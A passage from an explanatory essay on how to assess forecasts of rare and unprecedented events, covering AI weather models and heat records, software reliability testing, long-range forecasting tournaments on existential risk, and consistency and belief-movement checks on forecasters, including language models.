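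Measuring errors only on observed records favours Lerch's extremist, so Zhang and colleagues also made other comparisons. On the much smaller set of cases where HRES and one of the AI models both forecast a record, HRES had the smaller error. It also correctly forecast a larger share of the records at any given rate of false alarms. These checks make it unlikely that selection explains the whole result, but we can't tell from them how much it does explain.

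In October 2026 one of the same researchers helped to answer that. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022, using the same cases for every model. For heat, the models' forecasts of whether a record would fall came out like this:

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
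|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES forecasts records more often than the other models, so it catches more of them but also raises more false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the occasions on which a record fell, HRES was generally the best model, as in the earlier study. When they used a threshold-weighted squared error, which counts false alarms, HRES was by far the worst at longer ranges. Under a third score, computed after recalibrating every model's forecasts, no model was consistently best. Splitting the scores into components showed that the models were about equally good at discriminating between record and ordinary weather, with Pangu-Weather a little worse, and differed mostly in calibration.

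The threshold-weighted error also treats misses and false alarms unequally. If a model forecasts one degree below the old record and the temperature comes in one degree above it, the loss is 1. If the forecast is one degree above and the temperature one degree below, the loss is 3. Someone who issues heat warnings may well think a missed heatwave is worse than a false alarm, and for her the score penalizes the wrong error more heavily.

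Much of the disagreement comes from comparing single-number forecasts that mean different things. Developers usually train AI models of this type to minimise squared error, so the models forecast something close to the average of the possible outcomes, which seldom includes a record. HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, which sometimes does include one. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided this mismatch by comparing systems that issue many possible forecasts at once, which together give a probability. They compared two Google models with the European centre's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts, for heat over land in 2022.

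Three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores for whether a heat record would fall were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all of the physics-based forecasts, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models. Records fell about one and a half times as often as the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied. A standard statistical correction, of the kind weather services apply before publishing a forecast, closed about half of the gap in the Brier score.

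The results depend on which data count as the truth. Two widely used reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, but only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against the reconstruction that Wessel and colleagues preferred, the AI models beat the physics-based ensemble everywhere. Against the other, they lost much of their advantage and did worse on records at some ranges. Readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model was directly trained on, favoured the AI models, with Brier scores for records 7% to 19% better. A few wrongly recorded outcomes affect a comparison on ordinary questions only slightly, but for records a disagreement of a few tenths of a degree can decide whether there was an event at all.

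The hundreds of thousands of records also come from far fewer independent events, because one heatwave breaks records in thousands of neighbouring places for days. Wessel and colleagues tested only one year and one variable. Their finding overturns the general claim that AI models are worse at record heat, at least for models that forecast probabilities. But they did not test cold or wind, and they do not claim that AI models can extrapolate without limit. A heat record in one place may also resemble weather elsewhere in the model's training data, unlike an event with no comparable past cases.

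### Why testing cannot establish ultra-low failure rates

Some engineers need assurance about events so rare that no pooling will help. In civil aviation, the usual target for failures that would bring down an aircraft is less than one per billion flying hours, and since the 1980s software has controlled some functions where an error could cause such a failure. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked whether anyone could show that software meets such a target before it is used.

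By the 3/n rule, flight software would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to give 95% confidence that it fails less than once per billion hours. That would take one computer about 342,000 years, or a thousand computers running day and night 342 years. The test would also have to reproduce real flight conditions, including odd combinations of events that nobody thought of. Strictly, hours logged before any change to the software would no longer count.

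Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in terms of belief. If we start out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible, and the software then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). So however long it has worked, it has only an even chance of working for as long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a failure during the next ten-hour flight is about 1%, a million times the target.

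Someone who already had good reason to trust the software would estimate a lower failure rate. But if she tests it for 10,000 hours, more than a year, and then estimates one failure in a billion hours, the test provides only about 0.001% of the evidence she needs. She must have had nearly all her confidence before the test began, so we need to ask where it came from.

Littlewood and Strigini found the other sources of evidence too weak to support so strong a claim. Teams can write several versions of a program and let them vote, but different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so one cannot multiply the failure rates as if they were independent. Experience with earlier programs by the same developers helps only if the new program is similar, and few earlier programs have run for anything near a billion hours. A mathematical proof can show that the code meets its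 specification, but the specification may be wrong, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that is vastly larger than the failure rate in question.

Such software may still be safe, with a failure rate below one in a billion hours. A large fleet can supply evidence of this after the software enters service, but 5,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take 200 years to log three billion hours.

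The practical alternative is to design the system so that it does not need such a figure. If a simple mechanical backup can take over when the software fails, the software may only have to work 9,999 times out of 10,000. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that claim, and engineers can run that many. They still have to show that whatever makes the software fail won't also disable the backup.

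## Whether skill carries over to distant and unprecedented events

Seismologists can pool earthquakes from around the world, and engineers can at least count flying hours. Nobody can count past cases of AI wiping out humanity, and only one war has involved nuclear weapons. Trust in a forecast of such an event has to come from the forecaster's record on other questions. Carrying that trust over requires three premises:

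- Skill: the forecaster did better on resolved questions than a simple alternative, by more than luck would explain.
- Similarity: whatever made her good at those questions also helps with this one.
- Stability: she works on this question in the same way as she did when she earned her record.

Skill on ordinary questions may carry over only partly to distant ones. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.3. A forecaster who is two standard deviations better than average on ordinary questions should then expect to be only 0.6 standard deviations better than average on distant ones. If the correlation is zero, her record on ordinary questions is irrelevant to her skill on distant ones.

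There is good evidence of forecasting skill. Superforecasters have outperformed other people for years, and the best AI systems are now about level with them on questions that resolve within weeks or months. It is harder to establish that the questions used to test skill are similar to questions about distant or unprecedented events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the benchmark's resolved questions are mostly short-range and rich in data, and that the longer-range ones, which need more judgement, have not yet resolved.

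We do not know whether people who forecast well at short range can also do so at long range, according to *Is it so much to ask*, which cites a literature review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser. Old forecasts of distant events are little help in finding out. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that many are too imprecise to score.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years, the forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession,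 force or negotiation. Fifteen of the 47 forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders.

The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate forecast had an unfair advantage, because it used the frequencies that the researchers found afterwards.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: base rate | Borders: all forecasters |
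|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Even at 25 years, the proliferation experts' loss was half that of the base-rate forecast. On borders, the forecasters' loss was about a third lower than that of the base-rate forecast at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. Border experts did no better than the other forecasters. Errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

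The result for nuclear weapons depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared a weapon, and India and Pakistan did so within weeks of each other in 1998. Tetlock and colleagues found the experts' lead over non-experts highly significant, but their test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, although most countries appear six times. A calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that a little over half of the lead at 25 years came from those three countries, to which experts gave 72% on average and non-experts 52%. The rest came from experts giving lower probabilities than non-experts to countries that never declared a weapon, so the experts were not simply giving higher probabilities to every country.

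The researchers acknowledge that their result came from "easy questions in a placid period of history". They had deliberately chosen slow-moving subjects in which change was uncommon but not extremely rare. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.

One question in the study does resemble a question about an unprecedented event. In 1997 the forecasters gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts said 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. But 25 years without an attack was only about 1.09 times as probable under the experts' forecast as under the others', so it is hardly any evidence that the experts were more skilled. If someone had used a nuclear weapon in combat before 2007, the experts would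 have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73.

For longer horizons, the two groups gave almost the same estimates: 29% and 30% over 50 years, and 40% and 42% over 100 years. Knowing which group has the better record would therefore not change anyone's estimate much. The experts' figures are more consistent with each other, since their 5% risk per decade compounds to 40% over a century, whereas the other group's 13% would compound to 75%.

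Tetlock and colleagues also extended their error curves beyond the data. Just after 50 years, border forecasters would do no better than someone who always says 50%, while proliferation experts would still do better than that after 100 years. But always saying 50% is a poor strategy for uncommon events. Over 25 years, a forecaster who said that no country would ever go nuclear would have had less than half the error of one who always said 50%.

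### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022, was the largest attempt to compare people's views on the most distant risks. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some resolving within two years and others in 2100. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, and they could earn money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

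Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce an agreed answer, but the two groups did not agree. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The groups disagreed most about AI. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives the medians for extinction caused by AI as 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

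The outcome would not settle this disagreement. The superforecasters' probability that AI will not wipe out humanity by 2100 is only about 1.03 times the experts', so humanity's survival would be only slight evidence in the superforecasters' favor. If AI does wipe out humanity, nobody will be left to compare the scores. A reader deciding which group to believe has to rely on their records on other questions.

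Some of those questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 of them and finds no clear difference in accuracy between the camps. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that luck could easily explain. Members of the public did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters, including superforecasters, did not beat two simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend.

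The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their views of the long-run risks, and all the correlations were close to zero.

This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions reflects skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views about risk would show up as about 0.15, which is barely detectable with 169 people. Many of the questions were also about things that rarely happen or change slowly, where good and bad forecasters give similar answers. A reader's comment under the institute's announcement quotes the institute as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the participants most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators, so those questions could hardly separate the two groups. The tournament therefore does not show that short-range skill is useless for long-range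 questions, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or the reverse.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of their existing views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. In support of the second explanation, they point out that participants who were strongly convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. If people forecast differently when no one will score them, their record on scored questions is a poor guide to their other forecasts.

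The way a question is asked may affect the forecast even more than who answers it. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since many experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Others replied that even a much smaller effect could exceed the difference between the two groups. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

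The experts may not be typical of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement whose members take extinction risks unusually seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. So part of the gap between the two groups may be due to who signed up and who stayed.

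A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with more sharply opposed views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. An event would have to be about 200 times as probable if the catastrophe were coming as it would be otherwise to move someone from 0.12% to 20%.

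### Forecasting the progress of AI

AI progress is a hard case because forecasters with excellent records elsewhere have repeatedly underestimated it. In the tournament, participants gave these probabilities to outcomes that then occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
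| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. A general tendency to expect rapid change could produce this pattern without any special insight into either field.

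Later cases are less clear. Astral Codex Ten says that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize) that year. The article counts this forecast as a failure, but that holds only if mathematicians accept OpenAI's September 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven problems.

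In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. According to Good Judgment, the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. Five months later, the institute announced that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, which Good Judgment disputes. If AI systems soon take the lead, all three groups will have predicted too late a date, though the superforecasters will have been the closest.

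Defenders of the forecasters reasonably reply that even a good forecaster is sometimes surprised, and that successes in AI are correlated. A model that is unexpectedly good at mathematics will probably be unexpectedly good at other exams too. On this view, forecasters made one mistake between 2022 and 2026. They underestimated AI in general, and this affected their forecasts on many questions.

If the four outcomes in the table were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The evidence would then favour the experts by a factor of about 65. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the factor would be less than four. The reply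 can therefore explain much of the superforecasters' poor record as bad luck, which leaves only mild evidence that the experts understood AI better.

Critics answer that the usual method of forecasting may fail for AI progress. A superforecaster typically starts with a base rate and adjusts it a little for the details of the case. In 2022, the base rate for machines winning Olympiad gold was zero. People who reasoned from scaling laws, the observed patterns in how models improve with more computing power and data, had reason to expect rapid gains, although in most fields people who reason from one big idea forecast badly.

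Forecasts repeated over several years could help distinguish the two explanations. One surprise can make many answers wrong if people give them all at once, as the tournament's participants did in 2022. But forecasters who answer new questions every year learn from their earlier misses, and by Dawid's theorem a coherent one expects no lasting bias on any class of questions she could pick out in advance, such as questions about AI. If forecasters still underestimate AI after several years of corrections, a single shared error will be hard to defend as the explanation.

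Astral Codex Ten says this has happened every year, but its evidence is a collection of misses chosen afterwards. A fair test would fix a set of questions about AI each year and score all the answers, including those where progress was slower than expected.

The problem also matters for AI forecasters, which people who work on AI safety would like to use to judge AI policies. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that instructing a system to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress does not work, because the system raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what those views imply for each one.

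### Questions with a condition

Policy decisions usually require conditional forecasts. For example, a government may want to know how adopting a certain budget would change the chance of a stock market crash, rather than whether a crash will happen.

According to Astral Codex Ten, which gives no figures, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what they were supposed to assume. The tested models are now old, and the experts the article consulted expect gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters on such questions, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person. A new benchmark should give a better answer.

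The systems' skill on ordinary questions did not fully carry over to conditional questions, even though the subjects were presumably familiar. A forecast of a distant event often depends on a chain of conditions, so this weakness can also lead to worse answers to questions that aren't worded as conditionals.

A track record on conditional questions also builds more slowly, because a question counts only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, it takes about 7,850 conditional questions to show a skill gap that 785 ordinary questions would show.

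Even an accurate conditional forecast may not give a government the information it wants. Suppose that voters turn to the opposition when the economy is bad. The economy is more likely to be bad after an opposition victory, even though the victory did not cause the trouble. To estimate the effect of the vote itself, a forecaster has to hold the other causes fixed. The institute's researchers are testing this ability in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast. The researchers are betting that the gap between skill at ordinary forecasts and skill at conditional ones is similar in the game and in the real world.

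### When the calculation itself may be wrong

For some unprecedented events, scientists calculate a probability from theory, so nobody's forecasting record seems to matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is the chance of the event if the calculation is right. The full probability has to include the chance that it is wrong:

P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed).

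In their example, a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, while the chance that the report is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

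Making the calculation more precise does not help. With the same assumptions about flaws, different reports lead to these totals:

| Report's figure | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

The last row has a real counterpart. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. No argument is reliable enough to justify so low an estimate of the total risk.

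A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An influential safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step would give about a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The safety case did have a gap, because it relied on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth or the stars we see, without allowing for the fact that only people on surviving planets can make that observation. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out and repaired the argument. The corrected risk was still less than one in a trillion per year.

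The method's obvious weakness is its other assumption, the chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed. There are no data on this chance, and the answer depends heavily on it. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the report's original figure would barely change. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues ask what values would make the risk acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought such a low value needed an argument, which the safety report did not supply. Physicists could reply that finding a mistake in a proof of safety is no reason to think the danger is real, but that reply also assumes a value for the unknown probability.

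Using several independent arguments can reduce the risk that a flaw undermines a conclusion. The safety paper on black holes at the collider argued that they would decay at once, that any that did not decay would keep their electric charge, and that if stable, neutral black holes were dangerous, they would already have destroyed dense stars. If each argument had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be one in a billion. But arguments from the same field can share a mistaken assumption, just as separately written programs can share a bug.

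Ord and colleagues accept that their argument may also be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that one should take the report at face value and a 10% chance that their argument is right, the estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The same formula applies to the disagreement about extinction from AI, with the probability that skill carries over replacing the probability that a calculation is sound. Suppose someone is 80% confident that the superforecasters' skill carries over to this question, and would adopt the experts' 3% if it does not. Her estimate is 0.8 × 0.38% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 0.9%, more than double the superforecasters' figure. Someone who is 80% confident in the experts, and would otherwise adopt the superforecasters' figure, gets about 2.5%, a reduction of less than a fifth. The same 20% doubt therefore changes the lower estimate proportionally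 much more than the higher one.

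## Checks that do not wait for the outcome

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for another 74 years. Even a question that resolves in 2030 is little help to an AI developer who will have replaced the model by then. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence available much sooner, such as the forecaster's answers to related questions, how she revises her forecasts, or what other forecasters say. A forecaster can do well on any of these checks and still be wrong about the event.

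### Contradictions between answers

Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event X and, when asked separately, 50% to X not happening. The two figures should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, although this check doesn't show which. By her own figures, a ticket that pays 1 if X happens is worth 0.60, and one that pays 1 if it doesn't is worth 0.50. If she buys both at those prices, she pays 1.10 and gets back 1, so she loses 0.10 whether or not X happens.

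That sum is a crude measure of the mistake. Someone who says 89% for X and 1% for not-X is also 10 points out, and would also lose 0.10 by selling both tickets for 0.90, but the log score penalizes an error near 0% much more than one of the same size near 50%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore measure contradictions with the log score. They find the consistent pair of forecasts with the largest guaranteed improvement over the forecaster's own pair. For 60% and 50%, the best pair is about 55% and 45%, which lowers the total log loss by 0.010 whether or not X happens. For 89% and 1%, the guaranteed improvement is 0.057. A check fails if the improvement is at least 0.01.

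This threshold is lenient for rare events. A forecaster who gives an event a 0.1% chance under one wording and 1% under another is certain to lose only about 0.005, so she passes even though her answers differ by a factor of ten.

Other laws of probability provide further checks. An event cannot be more likely than something it implies, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The chance that X and Y both happen must equal the chance of X times the chance of Y given X.

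Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied four such checks to two OpenAI models. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Check | GPT-3.5: strong contradictions | GPT-4: strong contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| A question and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
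| Quantities that can only move one way, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule, which links the chance of X given Y to that of Y given X | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was far more consistent, except on Bayes' rule. That exception is partly due to the measure, which takes the square root of the difference between two products of probabilities, so a difference of only 0.04 is enough to count as a strong inconsistency.

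Fluri and colleagues then told the models to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. GPT-4 strongly contradicted itself on 5 of 175 pairs of opposites, down from 19. Its failures on reworded questions rose from 13 to 18 of 104, and its failures on Bayes' rule rose from 30 to 35 of 51. Those increases are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that fixing one kind of contradiction fixes the others.

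A strong system can still produce contradictory estimates. The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, yet Fluri and colleagues found positions where rotating or mirroring the board, which makes no difference to the game, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. The program must have been badly wrong about some positions, but such failures were rare.

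### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues ran ten checks for contradictions on a range of language models, then compared the results with each model's Brier score on questions that resolved in the summer of 2024. Of these, 242 came from Metaculus and Manifold, and language models wrote the other 1,000 from news articles. A correlation of 1 would mean that contradictions track the Brier score perfectly.

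| Measure of each model | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions about "X and Y" and "Y given X" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Contradictions between opposites | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on an exam in college subjects | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The checks should be compared with the exam, because models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. When contradictions were measured by guaranteed losses, the ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. A second measure, which allows for random variation in the answers, did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The check on conditional probabilities did well on both sets of questions, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the number of models was small, and the researchers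 left out any that scored worse than always saying 50%. They warn that the pattern may not hold for future models.

They also built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and replaces its answers with the nearest consistent ones. This made the answers more consistent on the checks the forecaster used, but not reliably on others, and it did not reliably improve accuracy.

The arithmetic of the Brier score suggests why. Suppose a forecaster's answer to a question implies a 60% chance of X, and her answer to the opposite question implies a 50% chance of X. Replacing both with 55% lowers her average Brier score by exactly 0.05², or 0.0025, whatever happens. Even a 20-point contradiction adds only 0.01. A model can therefore contradict itself often with little effect on its score, most of which comes from not knowing what will happen.

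A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass these checks. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone who always says 50% passes three of them, and by the rules they list, she passes seven of the ten. The three she fails include both checks that multiply conditional probabilities, because she gives 50% to two events both happening when her other answers imply 25%. She could pass all ten by treating the basic facts about the future as independent coin tosses and working out her other answers from them, but her forecasts would still contain no information about the world.

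A forecaster with a detailed but false picture of the world is a more realistic danger. Someone who is certain that AI progress will stop next year can answer a thousand questions about the 2030s without contradicting themselves. Training a model to pass the checks could make this worse, and Paleka and colleagues warn that the model might learn to pass them without forecasting any better.

They have also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve in 2028. Developers can run the checks now, and the 2028 outcomes will show whether the most consistent models were also the most accurate on longer-range forecasts.

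### How much a forecaster changes her mind

Anyone with a record of a forecaster's revisions can examine them before the question resolves. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (working paper 2019, journal article 2021), Augenblick and Rabin derive a test from the size of these revisions.

They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is also the Brier loss that an honest forecaster expects. If her forecast changes from p to p′, the squared change is (p′ − p)², and the uncertainty removed is p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

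(2p − 1)(p − p′).

A rational forecaster never expects her next forecast to be higher or lower than her current one, because if she did, she would change her forecast now. So p − p′ is zero on average, and at every step the squared change equals, on average, the uncertainty removed.

If she starts at 30%, her uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It is zero at resolution, so her squared changes must add up to 0.21 on average. Suppose she hears nothing until the outcome. Her forecast then jumps to 100% with probability 30%, a squared change of 0.49, or drops to 0% with probability 70%, a squared change of 0.09. The average is 0.21. Suppose instead that a report halfway through will move her to 60% or 0% with equal chances. Either move adds 0.09. The final jump from 60% adds 0.24 on average, but she reaches 60% only half the time, so it contributes 0.12. The total is again 0.21.

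The forecasts on a single question can show that a forecaster moved too much, but not too little. For a rational forecaster starting at 30%, the total of the squared changes can exceed 4.2 at most 5% of the time, because its average can't be above 0.21. Reaching 4.2 would take about 26 swings between 30% and 70%. A very small total can be rational. If a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and he never does, a good forecast rises in tiny steps and its squared changes add up to almost nothing.

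When forecasts show excess movement over many questions, those above 50% tend to fall afterwards and those below 50% tend to rise, because they were too extreme for the evidence behind them. Augenblick and Rabin show that overreacting to new information and forgetting old information both produce this pattern. Underreacting and sticking to a first impression generally produce too little movement.

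The movement test can detect a fault that a calibration check misses. A forecaster who remembers only the latest piece of news, but interprets it correctly, is calibrated. She still fails the test because her forecast swings back and forth without her ever becoming more certain.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 world events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the uncertainty removed. Excluding the final jump to the known outcome, the excess was 32%, so the test detected the problem even without outcomes. Forecasters with a lot of excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to have it in the second, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average.

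The test gave less striking results elsewhere. A website's formula for the chance of winning a baseball game moved about 7% too little, and prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much. The Betfair figure combines two larger errors, since prices overreacted early in events and underreacted late. Pooling opposite errors like these can make a flawed forecaster look rational. The Betfair pattern fits the finding in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

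The test has other limits. Revisions made from exactly 50% do not affect the result, because 2p − 1 is then zero. A forecaster who never revises passes until the outcome arrives, because she shows no movement and removes no uncertainty. Someone who invents news and reacts to it correctly also passes. Augenblick and Rabin accept that their test will not reject a person whose beliefs are rational responses to the wrong evidence.

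In simulations of a forecaster who overreacts moderately, the test detected the overreaction 23% of the time with 30 questions and 62% with 100.

An AI forecaster's answers can also vary randomly from run to run. If their standard deviation is 5 percentage points, each revision adds about 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, of excess movement. Daily runs for six weeks would add 0.21, as much movement as a rational forecaster who starts at 30% should show in total. Averaging several runs each day would separate this noise from real overreaction.

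### Scoring forecasters against each other

When a question will never resolve, an organiser can still pay forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two groups that cannot communicate, and pay each forecaster more the closer she comes to predicting the other group's median forecast. If she expects the other group to forecast well and carefully, her best prediction of that median is her own best estimate of the truth.

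The weakness of this method is that a forecaster's best answer depends on what she expects the others to say. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who forecast how many will die in pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is equally stable, however little work went into it, because nobody gains by changing their number alone.

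The proposed remedy is to include a forecaster who is known to work hard whatever the others do. The others then have to work hard to match her. This assumes that people who work hard arrive at the same answer.

Private information is another problem, because a forecaster has no reason to use a fact that the other group won't know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams address the problem of obscure facts, but not of unusual judgement, because a forecaster who thinks everyone else is mistaken still does better by giving the same forecast as them.

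They tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that resolved within a month, on subjects such as the weather, share prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 members of the public to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. Accuracy here is measured in standard deviations above the lottery group's average.

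| Group | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prizes drawn by lot | 0.34 |
| Prizes for closeness to the superforecasters | 0.52 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 0.53 |
| Superforecasters (17 people) | 0.87 |

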